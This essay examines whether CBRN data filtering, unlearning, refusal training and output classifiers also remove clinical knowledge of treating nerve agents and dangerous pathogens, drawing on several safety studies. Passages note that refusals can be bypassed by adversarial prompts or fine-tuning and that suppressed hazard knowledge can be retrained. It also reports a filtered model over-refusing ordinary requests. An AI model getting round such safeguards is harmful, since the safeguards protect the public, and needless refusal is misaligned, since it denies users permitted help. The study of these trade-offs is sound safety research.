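# Whether medical AI systems keep the knowledge of toxins and dangerous pathogens that filtered general models lose

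## What response knowledge is, and where a medical AI system could lose it

A large language model is a program that learns to produce text by training on an enormous collection of it. Clinicians already use them through public chatbots and tools inside electronic health record systems, as Warner, Grandhi and colleagues note in *Medmarks* (2026), a suite of medical tests for language models. Many medical systems start from a general model that another company trained. Some of those companies now remove text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons from the collection before training, so that the model cannot help anyone build one.

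Emergency physicians have to recognise nerve agent poisoning, anthrax and botulism and know what to give for each. Medical text on these subjects is close to the text about weapons that makers of general models have filtered out. It is not yet clear whether medical AI systems still have this knowledge after that filtering, and the answer has practical consequences.

Response knowledge is what a clinician needs to recognise, treat and contain harm from a toxin or pathogen, which includes signs, tests, antidotes and other drugs, decontamination and isolation. Hazard knowledge is whatever would help someone make, enhance or spread a chemical or biological agent. The two are easy to separate conceptually, since knowing how much atropine to give doesn't teach a doctor how to make sarin. But developers filter documents, and a document about treating sarin poisoning shares a lot of vocabulary and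 some facts with one about sarin as a weapon, so a filter meant to remove hazard knowledge could also remove response knowledge.

### A patient with suspected nerve agent poisoning

Nerve agents such as sarin and VX are chemically related to organophosphate pesticides and poison people in the same way. Both disable acetylcholinesterase, the enzyme that breaks down the chemical signal acetylcholine. Acetylcholine then builds up and keeps stimulating glands, airways and muscles.

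Suppose an ambulance brings in a man who collapsed while unloading drums, and nobody knows what was in them. His pupils are pinpoint, he is drooling and wheezing, and his muscles are twitching. These symptoms could come from a nerve agent. Nerve agents can cause convulsions within seconds and death from respiratory failure within minutes, according to the *Nerve Agents* page for hospitals on CHEMM, the US health department's site for chemical emergencies. An opioid overdose also shrinks the pupils and depresses breathing, so the clinician has to distinguish it from nerve agent poisoning.

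Staff have to protect themselves before they touch him. Contaminated skin or clothing can poison a rescuer by contact or vapour, so CHEMM's *Nerve Agents* guidance for ambulance crews requires Level A equipment, a sealed suit with its own air supply. Minnesota Poison Control System's *Nerve Agents Fact Sheet* (revised August 2026) accepts the lower Level B or C for staff who decontaminate patients at the hospital when they have no more specific information. Removing the man's clothes is vital, and *Nerve Agent Info for EMS and Hospitals* calls for decontaminating anyone who may have been exposed, ill or not. After decontamination, staff need only a gown and two layers of nitrile gloves.

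The next step is drug treatment. Atropine blocks the receptors through which acetylcholine drives secretions and tightens the airways. *Therapeutic Interventions in Organophosphate Poisoning*, a review of earlier reviews, gives the first adult dose as 1–3 mg into a vein. Published recommendations for how much to give after that range from 23.4 mg to 75 mg, over periods from minutes to about three days, and *Seizure and Status Epilepticus in Human Organophosphate Poisoning* finds no robust dose–response data to support them. An oxime, usually pralidoxime, restores the enzyme, but only before the bond between poison and enzyme "ages" and becomes permanent; the same review puts the limit at 48 hours. Benzodiazepines treat the seizures. If the man needs a breathing tube, the reference site OpenAnesthesia advises avoiding succinylcholine, a common muscle relaxant, where possible, and says sugammadex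 may be preferable to neostigmine for reversing certain other muscle relaxants.

*A complete, evidence-based review on novichok poisoning* notes that nerve agent cases are few but states that every physician must know how to recognise and manage them at once. Pesticide poisoning is a serious problem in farming regions across the world, so the core of the treatment appears in the literature on pesticides as well as the literature on nerve agents.

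### Why a filter might catch the pages that teach this

Clinicians learn all this from government emergency guidance, poison-centre fact sheets, toxicology reviews and specialist reference sites. Much of the guidance describes the agent before it turns to the patient. CHEMM's hospital page opens with the agents' volatility, solubility and appearance. The medical guideline from ATSDR, the US agency for toxic substances, has a table of the physical properties of tabun, sarin, soman and VX, together with exposure limits and a short history of their use in war and terrorism. Clinicians have good reason to read that material, since volatility affects whether a patient's clothes endanger other people in the room. But *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) also lists properties and health effects among the things that a chemical attacker would need to understand.

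How much of this a filter removes depends on how it works. *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) describes a filter that Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, built for all four CBRN categories. A classifier scores every document for harmfulness, and the filter removes the whole of any document that scores above a chosen threshold, so the atropine dose is lost along with the table of properties. Anthropic also tested a scoring method that measured how densely a document names hazardous substances. The Minnesota fact sheet, which lists cyclosarin, sarin, soman, tabun, VX and Novichok in its first entry, would presumably score high on that measure. Combining this method with a small language model trained on labelled examples brought no consistent benefit, so Anthropic used the small model alone.

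The published checks don't show whether the small model would let the fact sheet through. The researchers had no labelled documents, so they generated harmful ones from answers to weapons-related test questions and harmless ones from answers to ordinary chemistry and biology questions. Clinical toxicology, which sits between the two, was not a separate category. The researchers also read samples of what the filter had flagged in the real data and judged the flags correct, which is some reassurance. But they also report that an over-aggressive filter does its main damage in chemistry and biology.

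A filter for biology alone is less likely to remove the knowledge needed to treat the man from the loading bay. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models on filtered text. Their filter sent any document containing two or more words from a list to a classifier. They drew the list from papers on dangerous biology, so a page on sarin would probably get through and a page on anthrax might not. They also note that several large companies mention filtering, but none gives precise details of what it removed or how.

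My own guess would be beside the point here, but the two bodies of writing suggest an expectation.

The literature on pesticides often discusses atropine, oximes and washing with soap and water, and it bears little resemblance to writing about weapons. A model could therefore learn about these measures there even if a CBRN filter removed every page on sarin. The model is more likely to lose details that appear only in pages on nerve agents, such as the delayed onset of symptoms that can follow skin contact with fourth-generation agents, the group that includes Novichok.

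### Four points at which an answer can go missing

Pretraining data filtering acts first, removing selected text before a model's initial training so that the model never learns from it. If none of the remaining text teaches the same fact, the model won't know it, however the question is worded. In practice, the loss is a matter of degree. Chen and colleagues' filter cut accuracy on hazard questions from 33.7% to 30.8%, where guessing gives 25%. The margin over guessing therefore fell by a third, from 8.7 points to 5.8.

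Unlearning comes after the model has learned. It is further training meant to suppress knowledge that the model already has. The method in *The WMDP Benchmark*, which Li and colleagues call CUT, adjusts the model to minimise a sum of two penalties:

L = L_forget + α · L_retain

The forget term is small when the model's internal activity on hazardous text is close to the original model's activity, shifted towards a novice's. To find the direction of the shift, Li and colleagues tell the model that it is a novice at a topic, then that it is an expert, and subtract one pattern of activity from the other. The retain term is small when activity on ordinary text stays as it was, and α sets the balance between the two terms. On one model, Zephyr-7B, accuracy on biological hazard questions fell from 65.5% to 29.3%, while accuracy on a broad test of general knowledge fell from 58.5% to 57.0%. But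 CUT also removed introductory virology, which is much closer to what a doctor needs. Li and colleagues did not try it on chemistry because they were unsure that the benefit would outweigh the harm to general abilities.

Unlearned knowledge is somewhere between absent and withheld, so "suppressed" is the safer word for it. Li and colleagues could not recover it by reading the model's internal activity, but they say that CUT does not stop someone with the weights from teaching it to the model again.

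Refusal training teaches a model to decline certain requests, and it more clearly leaves the underlying knowledge in place. A model might decline to discuss sarin with the man's doctor while retaining everything on the CHEMM page. People can get round refusals with adversarial prompts or remove them with further training.

A deployment classifier is a separate program that screens a model's inputs and outputs and can block an answer. The model again keeps the knowledge, and the operator can adjust the classifier without retraining anything.

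A doctor can tell when her request is refused or blocked, and she can turn to another source. She may not notice a gap in the model's knowledge, because the model can still write a fluent paragraph about pinpoint pupils and get the oxime wrong.

### How developers make medical systems, and what each kind inherits

One way to build a medical AI system is to take an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, run and modify, and fine-tune it on medical text, questions or cases. The fine-tuned model inherits the effects of any filtering or unlearning applied to the original, or base, model. It also inherits the base model's refusals, though researchers have found that even harmless fine-tuning can weaken safeguards. It doesn't inherit classifiers, which are part of the original company's service. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), which covers two open-weight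 models trained on filtered data, warns developers that they may need to add safeguards to match the protection on the company's own service.

Fine-tuning generally improves medical performance. Warner and colleagues compared models by mean win rate, a score built from comparisons with the other models across many tests, and found 0.502 for Google's MedGemma 27B against 0.461 for its base model, Gemma 3 27B. However, Baichuan-M3 scored slightly below its base model on questions with checkable answers. Fine-tuning can also restore only the knowledge that its training material contains, so a set of examination questions that never mentions pralidoxime will not teach a model about it.

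A retrieval system fetches documents from the medical literature or from guidelines when a question is asked, and the model writes its answer from them. This can fill a gap left by filtering, since O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models could still use hazardous information when it was in the text they were given. Circuit-breaking, a related suppression method that scrambles the model's internal processing of a topic, interfered even with the use of supplied text. Retrieval can also provide information revised after the model was trained. The gpt-oss models have a knowledge cutoff of June 2024, two years before the Minnesota centre last revised its sheet. However, retrieval can fail at the search step. If the doctor types in only the man's signs, the right page won't turn up until something connects those signs with organophosphates.

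The last way is to sell a clinical edition of a general assistant. The vendor controls everything from the training data to the classifiers, so the edition can inherit all four losses, but the vendor can also reverse some of them. Li and colleagues propose a similar arrangement called structured access, in which ordinary users get the unlearned model and users approved after identity checks get the unrestricted one. They mention virology researchers, and clinicians would be natural candidates too.

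| Point of loss | State of the knowledge | Fine-tuned open-weight model | Retrieval system | Clinical edition of a general assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining data filtering | Absent or thinned | Inherits it; medical text may fill the gap | Inherits it; fetched documents may fill the gap | Inherits it if the vendor filtered |
| Unlearning | Suppressed | Inherits it; further training may revive the knowledge | Inherits it; the model may also fail to use fetched text | Inherits it unless approved users get another model |
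| Refusal training | Present, withheld | Inherits it, perhaps weakened | Inherits it from the model that writes the answer | Inherits it unless the vendor relaxes it |
| Deployment classifier | Present, withheld | Free of it unless the developer adds one | Inherits it if the model runs on a vendor's screened service | Inherits it unless the vendor relaxes it |

Products often mix these methods, and a fine-tuned model with retrieval takes on the liabilities of both columns.

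### What WMDP-Bio and HealthBench measure

The two tests that come up most often do not measure response knowledge, so we cannot use their scores to compare how much of it each system has.

WMDP-Bio is the biology part of Li and colleagues' benchmark, a set of four-choice questions used as a proxy for hazard knowledge. The 4,157-question version of the benchmark has 412 questions on chemistry and 1,520 on biology, which cover six topics: dual-use virology, bioweapons and bioterrorism, reverse genetics, enhanced pandemic pathogens, viral vectors, and expanding access to agents. Li and colleagues kept mainly to offensive knowledge because unlearning defensive knowledge could harm legitimate users. That was sensible for their purpose, but it means a developer can use the WMDP-Bio score to check whether a model lost hazard knowledge, but not whether it also lost knowledge of treatment. The score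 is flawed even as a measure of hazard knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues found that always picking the longest answer gets 46% right.

OpenAI built HealthBench with 262 physicians from 60 countries, who wrote criteria for judging a model's answers in 5,000 realistic health conversations. *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025), a literature survey, describes its seven themes and five axes of evaluation. HealthBench does score treatment advice, but its conversations are mostly with patients, as Warner and colleagues point out, and its headline score is an average. Suppose that ten of the 5,000 conversations concerned nerve agents or organophosphates (the number is invented). A model that failed all ten completely would lose about 0.2 points out of 100, which is too little to notice. The survey raises a similar concern that models with strong overall scores remain unreliable in emergencies.

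A model with a low WMDP-Bio score and a high HealthBench score could therefore treat the man from the loading bay correctly or incorrectly. Finding out which requires several kinds of evidence, on three questions. The first is whether general models lose response knowledge when their makers filter training data or apply unlearning. The second is whether medical developers restore that knowledge with fine-tuning or retrieval, or block it again with refusals and classifiers. The third is whether clinicians use the resulting systems. For nerve agents, CHEMM directs clinicians to call their regional poison center, an alternative that predates all of these systems.

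## The Deep Ignorance models: what a biological hazard filter removes

The clearest way to find out whether filtering removes a model's response knowledge is to train two models that differ only in their data. That is expensive, and companies that filter have published very little about the effects. O'Brien and colleagues, from the non-profit research group EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, did this for biology under a $476,000 compute contract and released the models. They wanted open-weight models that would still lack knowledge of biological weapons after someone modified them. They did not study patient care, but they describe the filter in enough detail for a reader to infer a good deal about what else it removed.

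### How the filter chooses documents

A filter needs examples of what to remove. O'Brien and colleagues took theirs from the makers of WMDP-Bio, who had gathered 24,453 research papers containing the kind of knowledge that the test covers, and a further 66,360 on general biology. A language model, Llama 3.3 70B, read the hazard-related papers and listed the technical terms in each. It then went through the list again and kept only terms that bear on biological risk by themselves. The team also dropped terms that were too common in ordinary biology, requiring hazard-related papers to account for at least 40% of a term's appearances. That left 6,178 terms. (The main text gives all 24,453 papers as the source of the list. An appendix gives 15,231, the portion in the filter's own training set.)

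The team printed a random sample of 100 terms, many of which a doctor would recognise. Virus families and laboratory materials make up much of the sample, but it also includes "inactivated vaccine", "immunosuppressive therapies", "subclinical case", "microcephaly" and elvitegravir, an HIV drug. A reference page on a viral infection could easily contain two such terms. None of the 100 refers to a nerve agent or any other chemical weapon.

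The filter counts the listed terms in every document. A document with fewer than two stays in the training data without further checks. A document with two or more goes to a classifier, a small text model called ModernBERT-Large that the team had trained on 198,184 labelled documents. The classifier reads a long document in pieces and estimates the probability that each piece contains hazard knowledge. If any piece scores above 0.0105, roughly 1%, the filter removes the whole document. The team set the threshold that low because they preferred removing too much to removing too little.

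The training labels suggest that this classifier would lean towards removing a paper on caring for anthrax patients. A keyword filter excluded the topics of WMDP-Bio's biosecurity questions from its general biology papers. Clinical papers on anthrax were therefore probably missing from the harmless examples, and the classifier had few chances to learn that a text can name a dangerous pathogen and still be ordinary medicine. Its training did include about 75,000 web pages that contained blocklisted terms, which Llama had sorted into hazardous and harmless. But the team instructed Llama to mark borderline text as hazardous, and to lean the same way on technical text about COVID.

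### What the strong and weak filters removed

The models were trained first on 500 billion tokens (words or fragments of words) of web text, then on another 50 billion in a stage called annealing, which contains more science and more worked questions. Half of the annealing text is web pages, about 23% is academic papers, and about 7% is Wikipedia.

O'Brien and colleagues illustrate the filter with the sentence "Cover your cough to prevent spreading pathogens." In their diagram, the blocklist catches the word "pathogens", then the classifier labels the sentence harmless and it is kept. But they made little use of the classifier for the two filtered models they focus on. The strong filter has no classifier and removes every document with two or more blocklisted terms, which came to 8.42% of the web documents in the first stage and 9.36% of the documents in annealing. The weak filter is identical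 in the first stage and uses the classifier only in annealing, where it removed 4.96% of documents. It replaces these with documents that passed the classifier, to keep the amount of science about the same.

The first stage contained about 410 million documents, so each filter dropped about 34.5 million of them based on keywords alone. Even the weak filter therefore uses only keywords to screen most of the model's training text.

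When the team tested the keyword blocklist on labelled research papers and web pages, it caught 98% of the documents they wanted to remove, but only 44% of the documents it caught were in that group. The 44% would presumably be lower on the real web, where hazard-related documents are much rarer than in a test set. A stricter definition of hazard removes far fewer documents. The team also trained a model with the classifier applied in both stages and its threshold raised to 0.5, and that filter removed only 0.94% of first-stage documents and 2.02% of annealing documents. They released this model but left it out of their comparison of filters, although it is the version that a medical developer might most want to know about.

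All the models have the same architecture and 6.9 billion parameters, and each was trained on 550 billion tokens. For the filtered models, the team repeated a little of the remaining text to reach that total. Any consistent difference in scores should therefore come from the filter. The models are weak even by the standards of 2025, because the team stopped training once the unfiltered model passed 50% on WMDP-Bio and spent the rest of its budget on comparisons. The unfiltered model reached 52.79%, compared with 72.43% for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, an open-weight model of similar size. The models also weren't trained to follow instructions, so they aren't usable as assistants.

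### Scores on hazard knowledge and on everything else

Since a model can score well on WMDP-Bio by picking the longest answer, O'Brien and colleagues made two stricter versions. One drops the 405 questions that three other models all answered correctly without seeing the question, which leaves 868. The other has 1,076 questions and never shows the model the four choices together. Each choice is scored separately, and the one to which the model assigns the highest probability counts as its answer. Guessing gives 25% on both versions.

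Deep Ignorance used four tests of general ability. MMLU has multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, and PIQA covers everyday physical reasoning. In LAMBADA the model predicts the last word of a passage, and in HellaSwag it chooses the most plausible continuation of a scene.

| | Unfiltered | Strong filter | Weak filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-stage documents removed | none | 8.42% | 8.42% |
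| Annealing documents removed | none | 9.36% | 4.96% |
| WMDP-Bio, choices shown | 42.97% | 35.37% | 33.99% |
| WMDP-Bio, choices hidden | 36.34% | 24.44% | 26.77% |
| MMLU | 44.92% | 43.21% | 44.82% |
| Average of the four general tests | 56.05% | 55.53% | 57.88% |

When the answer choices are hidden, the filtered models do about as well as guessing, so they seem to lack the hazard knowledge. When the choices are shown, the unfiltered model beats guessing by 18 points and the weakly filtered one by 9, half the margin. Some of those 9 points may come from skill at multiple-choice questions, which the team suspects distorted several of its results, but some may come from hazard knowledge that survived the filter.

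The general scores barely change. The weakly filtered model gains nearly two points on average, but I would not read much into that.

Most of the gain comes from LAMBADA, where the score rises from 47.08% to 54.05%. Most of the improvement is probably noise, since the unfiltered model gets 51.87% on the same test elsewhere in the paper. The only hint that filtering harms performance is a 1.7-point drop on MMLU with the strong filter, which O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge as a slight regression in a blog post about the work. They write that the results surprised them and left them thinking that filtering too little is a more common problem than filtering too much.

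### What "no observed degradation" covers

That lesson depends on the quality of the tests behind it. O'Brien and colleagues report "no observed degradation to unrelated capabilities" in their abstract. The word "unrelated" matters a great deal for medicine, because knowing how to treat anthrax is clearly related to knowing about anthrax.

The team divided MMLU to match this distinction. One score averaged 53 of its 57 subjects, which the filter should not affect. A second, for relevant but benign biology, combined high-school and college biology. The team left virology and medical genetics out of both scores because they overlap too much with WMDP-Bio. That was reasonable for their purpose, since they could not have told whether a drop in the virology score meant that the filter had removed useful knowledge or only the hazardous knowledge it targeted. But a hospital would need to know which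 had happened. Virology is also the subject in which Li and colleagues' unlearning method caused collateral damage.

MMLU's other medical subjects, which include clinical knowledge, college medicine and professional medicine, are part of the 53-subject average. If a filtered model lost 10 points on each of those three, the average would fall by 30/53, or less than 0.6 of a point, assuming every subject counts equally. That is too little to notice. Separate scores for the three subjects would help only a little, because general medicine exam questions are mostly about common conditions and only a handful could concern botulism or plague.

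The team concede part of this, listing as a limitation that removing so much data may change a model in ways that standard benchmarks miss.

Their explanation of why filtering works gives a more specific reason for concern. Other researchers had found that filtering out toxic text does not reliably make a model safer. In the version published at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, O'Brien and colleagues suggest that biology is different because scientific facts are precise and come from a small subset of the training documents, so removing those documents removes the facts, whereas a model can pick up a rude or compliant manner almost anywhere. If that is right, the same should be true of facts about treating rare infections. A model can learn from millions of pages that doctors give antibiotics for bacterial infections. Far fewer pages explain that botulism antitoxin stops paralysis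 from spreading but does not reverse it, and those pages are likely to contain blocklisted terms.

However, medical advice gets copied. More than 91% of the web documents passed the filter, and news stories, patient leaflets and revision notes repeat official guidance on outbreaks. Many of these would contain fewer than two listed terms. The most likely outcome is therefore an uneven loss of knowledge, much as with nerve agents.

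### Clinical text among the removed documents

The filter did catch medical writing. In an appendix, O'Brien and colleagues print two randomly chosen documents from each of six sources, all of which the weak filter removed during annealing. The classifier had therefore had its chance to keep them. Seven of the twelve are about disease or its treatment:

- a review of whether infections help cause Crohn's disease
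- a study of blood cells from patients with hepatitis B
- a summary of research on lung transplant rejection
- a Wikipedia article on why doctors combine antibiotics
- a news item on the deadliest viruses
- an answer about protein levels in prostate cancer
- an answer about making amoxicillin work against resistant bacteria

The other five include a report on oil prices during the pandemic, an article on a cancelled basketball tournament, and a programmer's question about protecting software from copying, and none of the twelve describes a weapon.

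Twelve documents are too few to estimate a percentage, and the team sampled equally from each source even though most of the removed documents were academic papers. We learn more from the team's description of those papers as commonly biomedical, public health and virology. The team says that the filters probably have high false-positive rates and that better ones should be possible.

The article on combining antibiotics is the closest of the twelve to response knowledge. None of them is a guide to treating anthrax or isolating an Ebola patient, but the sample is too small for that to mean much. Nobody outside the team can search the removed text for such a guide, because the team withheld it as a precaution.

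### What carries over to a medical model

Three of the team's results are relevant to what a medical company would get if it built on a base model with this kind of filter.

O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned their filtered models on unrelated Wikipedia articles, and the models' scores on WMDP-Bio did not change. Models trained on unfiltered data and then put through circuit-breaking, which suppresses knowledge after training, quickly recovered it after the same fine-tuning. A company that fine-tunes a suppressed model might therefore restore hazard knowledge by accident, but it would have to supply the missing text to restore that knowledge in a filtered model. Even after deliberate attempts to retrain the hazard knowledge into them, the filtered models scored below the unfiltered model. These results concern hazard knowledge, so experiments that remove medical knowledge itself are a better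 guide to how easily clinical facts return.

Practice with examination questions did not close the gap. To test whether the filtered models scored lower only because they were unused to the format, the team trained the unfiltered and weakly filtered models on 98,764 multiple-choice questions, after screening the questions with the blocklist. On WMDP-Bio with the choices shown, the unfiltered model rose from 43.55% to 45.62% and the weakly filtered one from 33.87% to 35.83%. The gap stayed at nearly ten points. Medical developers often fine-tune on examination questions, so a medical model's higher score afterwards could come from a similar practice effect while the gap in knowledge remains.

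The filter removed facts about biological hazards but left most of the models' ability to understand a passage on the subject. The team had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write 1,000 questions from the abstracts of hazard-related papers. The filtered models scored close to guessing without the abstract, but nearly as well as the unfiltered model when given it. This is encouraging for clinical products that look up their answers, because a model with this sort of gap could presumably still read a page on botulism and answer from it.

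The test did not closely resemble clinical use. O'Brien and colleagues had told Claude to keep biodefence out of the questions, so the questions did not cover protection or treatment. Each abstract contained the answer, and the team compare the set-up to a search that always finds the right page, with nothing misleading or contradictory beside it. A real search can return two guidelines that disagree on a dose. Even with the passage, the filtered models stayed slightly behind the unfiltered ones. The team think this may be because the best answers combine the passage with what the model learned in training, and a doctor with an unusual case needs that combination more than most users.

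Deep Ignorance suggests a use for this in models that a company runs on its own servers. The company could keep dual-use facts out of the model and store them in a separate database that only trusted users can access. A hospital could then get the specialist material without anyone having to train a second model. This would not work for a downloadable model, since anyone could attach a database to it.

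### Anthropic's filter and its 33% reduction

The CBRN filter that Chen and colleagues tested at Anthropic in August 2025 does cover nerve agents. They also trained matched pairs of models from scratch and report that filtering cut performance on hazard questions by 33%.

That 33% is the share of the margin over the 25% expected from guessing that the filtered model lost. Its accuracy fell from 33.7% to 30.8%, a drop of 2.9 points, or about 9% of the score. Measuring from 25% is fairer because filtering can't lower the score expected from guessing, but it turns a small drop in points into a large percentage.

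The drop looks real. Chen and colleagues report an uncertainty of 0.4 points for each score. If those are standard errors, the 2.9-point difference is about five times its standard error. The 33% figure is much less precise, since any value from 22% to 44% would fit the data.

The bigger difficulty is how little hazard knowledge the unfiltered model had. If a model either has the knowledge to answer a question or guesses at random, a score of 33.7% means it had the knowledge to answer about one question in nine, and 30.8% means about one in thirteen. Even these fractions may be too high if the model used shortcuts such as answer length. The experiment shows that a filter can reduce a small amount of hazard knowledge, but it provides little evidence about how much a far more capable model would lose, and less about response knowledge. If the unfiltered model was also close to guessing on antidotes,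 a test of antidotes could hardly have detected a loss.

In one respect, Chen and colleagues checked more thoroughly than O'Brien and colleagues for harm to subjects close to the filtered material. They scored MMLU's chemistry and biology questions separately and found no significant drop at the threshold they chose. But general chemistry is some distance from toxicology, and medicine appears only in their overall MMLU score, where a loss would be as hard to see as in the 53-subject average.

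Claude 3.5 Sonnet with written instructions sorted the artificial test documents better than any other classifier Chen and colleagues tried. But when they used it as a second check on the small model's decisions, the resulting filter slightly raised the score on hazard questions, which it was meant to lower. They suspect that real documents differ too much from the artificial ones. If so, a classifier's scores on artificial documents are also a poor guide to how it would treat a real fact sheet from a poison centre. Chen and colleagues don't report what share of documents their filter removed or give examples, so there is nothing like the twelve documents to check.

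### What a direct test would take

Neither team asked a filtered and an unfiltered model the same questions about antidotes, treatment or isolation. For infections, the expensive part of that experiment, training the models, is already done. Anyone can download the unfiltered model and its filtered counterparts, including the one with the 0.5 threshold, and ask each of them which drugs to give for plague or how to isolate a patient with Ebola. Running the test with and without the relevant guideline would show how much of any loss a good search could make up for.

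The comparison would need about 2,000 questions to show a real loss of five points clearly. With 400 questions and accuracy around 40%, each model's score has a standard error of about 2.5 points, so a loss of that size could be mistaken for chance. The models' general weakness is a harder problem. If the unfiltered model knows little about plague, its score has little room to fall, as in Anthropic's comparison, and a null result would not show that filtering larger models does no harm.

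The released models are of little help for testing knowledge of nerve agents, because their filter targeted biology. Anthropic's matched pair would suit this better, but Chen and colleagues do not mention releasing it.

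## Experiments that remove medical knowledge and measure how easily it returns

O'Brien and colleagues and Chen and colleagues filtered out text related to weapons, so any loss of medical knowledge was a side effect that their tests could barely detect. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed medical knowledge on purpose. They wanted to study filters for dangerous knowledge, but the models they could train were too small to show much dangerous ability even without filtering, so they used medicine as a substitute. A model of 1.8 billion parameters learns enough medicine to beat guessing on exams, and biology is close enough to medicine to show whether a filter also damages knowledge of neighboring subjects.

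These experiments show how a model answers after losing clinical knowledge, and how much medical text it takes to repair those answers. The effect on biology also matters, because biology is related to the knowledge removed here, as medicine is to the weapons knowledge that a company filters out.

Rathi and Radford defined medicine to include symptoms, diagnoses, treatments, drugs, devices, human physiology, virology, immunology and disease. They kept public health, epidemiology, psychiatry and pregnancy. They would therefore remove a page on botulism antitoxin but might keep one on tracing an outbreak. Neither list includes toxicology, but caring for a poisoned patient clearly counts as treatment.

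### Cutting words instead of documents

The filters used in Deep Ignorance and at Anthropic remove whole documents. Rathi and Radford compared this approach with filtering individual tokens. In their collection, medical content was spread thinly across ordinary web pages, and only about 23% of documents had no medical tokens. Their document classifier marked 18% of documents as medical, but only about half of the tokens in those documents were medical. A document filter therefore removes a lot of non-medical text and still leaves medical sentences in the pages it keeps.

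To filter tokens, the researchers first needed millions of examples labelled as medical or non-medical, too many to label by hand. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into thousands of features, many of which respond to a recognisable subject. Claude models described the features of Google's Gemma 2 9B and picked out the medical ones, of which 600 passed a quality check. A token counted as medical if it strongly activated at least two of these features. It also counted if it activated one of them even weakly and was next to a medical token, and the researchers repeated this step until no more tokens qualified. The second rule catches whole phrases, such as "insert the catheter", where a keyword list would catch only "catheter".

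Running that procedure over a whole training collection would take too much computation, so Rathi and Radford used its labels to train a small classifier. The classifier uses the text on both sides of each word, since "virus" could belong to medicine or to computer security. They tried using its output in two ways. With loss masking, the medical words stay in the model's input, but the model isn't trained to predict them. With removal, a placeholder replaces each medical word in the input.

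A hazard filter that worked this way could, in principle, cut the table of physical properties from a nerve agent fact sheet and leave the atropine dose. If the filter used removal, replacing every mention of sarin with a placeholder, the model could learn the dose without learning which poison atropine treats. Masking would keep "sarin" in the text the model reads while it learned to predict "atropine". Rathi and Radford did not test this, and masking eliminates the target knowledge less completely than removal does.

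### What the filtered models lost

The models ranged from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters and were trained on educational web pages. At the largest size, token removal produced a 7,000-fold "compute slowdown" in medicine, meaning that the filtered model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the compute. Document filtering produced a slowdown of about 30-fold. Both slowdowns grew with model size, because extra compute improved the unfiltered models at medicine much more than it improved the filtered ones.

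The 7,000 is easy to misread as the share of medical knowledge lost. Prediction error, or loss, falls very slowly as compute rises, roughly as

L ∝ C^(−α)

where L is the loss, C is the compute and α is a small number. If α were 0.05 (an invented value), a 7,000-fold slowdown would mean a loss about 56% higher than the unfiltered model's, and a 30-fold slowdown would mean one about 19% higher. Those are big differences for a language model, but much less dramatic than the headline figure.

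The filtered models scored around chance on MedMCQA, which comes from Indian medical entrance exams, and MedQA-USMLE, which uses questions in the style of the US licensing exam. Token filtering slightly lowered scores in biology and had no visible effect on other subjects.

Rathi and Radford also gave the largest models some chat training and asked them health questions that people commonly type into search engines. Claude Sonnet 4 graded the answers. Token filtering made the models answer correctly about a tenth as often according to the paper's main text, or as little as a twentieth as often according to a chart caption.

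They printed the answers to five randomly chosen questions, including one about how adults usually get botulism. The unfiltered model correctly described food contaminated with *Clostridium botulinum* and its toxin. The model trained with masking attributed botulism to bullying, peer pressure and social media, and the one trained with removal wrote about cell division. No clinician would act on either answer. The document-filtered model's answer was more worrying because someone who knew little about botulism could believe it. It correctly described botulism as a foodborne illness but attributed it to *Salmonella*, *E. coli*, *Listeria* and toxins from fungi. Document filtering is the method that O'Brien and colleagues and Anthropic used.

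A model with a gap like this would be safer if it declined the question. Rathi and Radford tried to train their models to refuse health questions and answer everything else. The token-filtered model learned this well, refusing health questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, with no notable rise in other refusals. The document-filtered model refused ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones. Rathi and Radford suspect that the token-filtered models were separating words they had been trained on from words they had not. If so, a hazard-filtered model could learn to decline questions about anthrax, but it would have difficulty distinguishing a question about treating anthrax from one about using it as a weapon, since both would be unfamiliar. Small versions of the token-filtered models had similar difficulty and were worse than unfiltered ones at distinguishing infectious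 disease from neurology.

### How much medical text brings it back

Rathi and Radford measured recovery by fine-tuning each model on research papers from PubMed until it predicted unseen papers as well as the unfiltered model did. They compared filtering with RMU, an unlearning method from Li and colleagues that scrambles a trained model's internal activity on the target subject. In models with 1.8 billion parameters, undoing token removal took 13 times as much text as undoing RMU. Masking took three times as much, and document filtering took one and a half times as much.

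Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, used much of the same design with models of 113 million to about 1 billion parameters, and added a method that suppresses medical knowledge during training. Their filter first removes the most medical documents, up to 20% of all the text. The model then trains normally on the rest, but after every 50 steps it takes one step of gradient ascent on the most medical of the removed documents. Gradient ascent reverses the usual training update, so this step makes the model worse at predicting those documents.

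The table gives their results for the largest model. The last two columns show how much higher each model's loss was than the unfiltered model's in predicting the correct answers to questions, before any medical fine-tuning.

| Method | PubMed tokens needed to match the unfiltered model | Relative to document filtering | Extra loss, medical questions | Extra loss, biology questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
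| Document filtering | 0.10 million | 1× | 1.27 | 0.44 |
| Token filtering | 0.23 million | 2.2× | 3.04 | 1.01 |
| Document filtering, then RMU | 0.15 million | 1.5× | 4.69 | 1.13 |
| Document filtering with suppression | 2.09 million | 20.4× | 4.09 | 0.59 |

RMU did better than document filtering in this experiment but worse in Rathi and Radford's. The results don't conflict, because Glarou and Jaggi applied RMU to a model that had already been filtered, while Rathi and Radford used it instead of filtering. The advantage of suppression grew with model size. Relearning the removed knowledge took about 3 times as much text as it did after document filtering at 113 million parameters, and 20 times as much at 1 billion.

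A hundred thousand tokens is roughly 75,000 words, about the length of a novel, and the model processes them in two or three training steps. Even the 2.09 million tokens needed to undo suppression are only 0.01% of the tokens used in its original training. A model seems unlikely to relearn medicine from 75,000 words.

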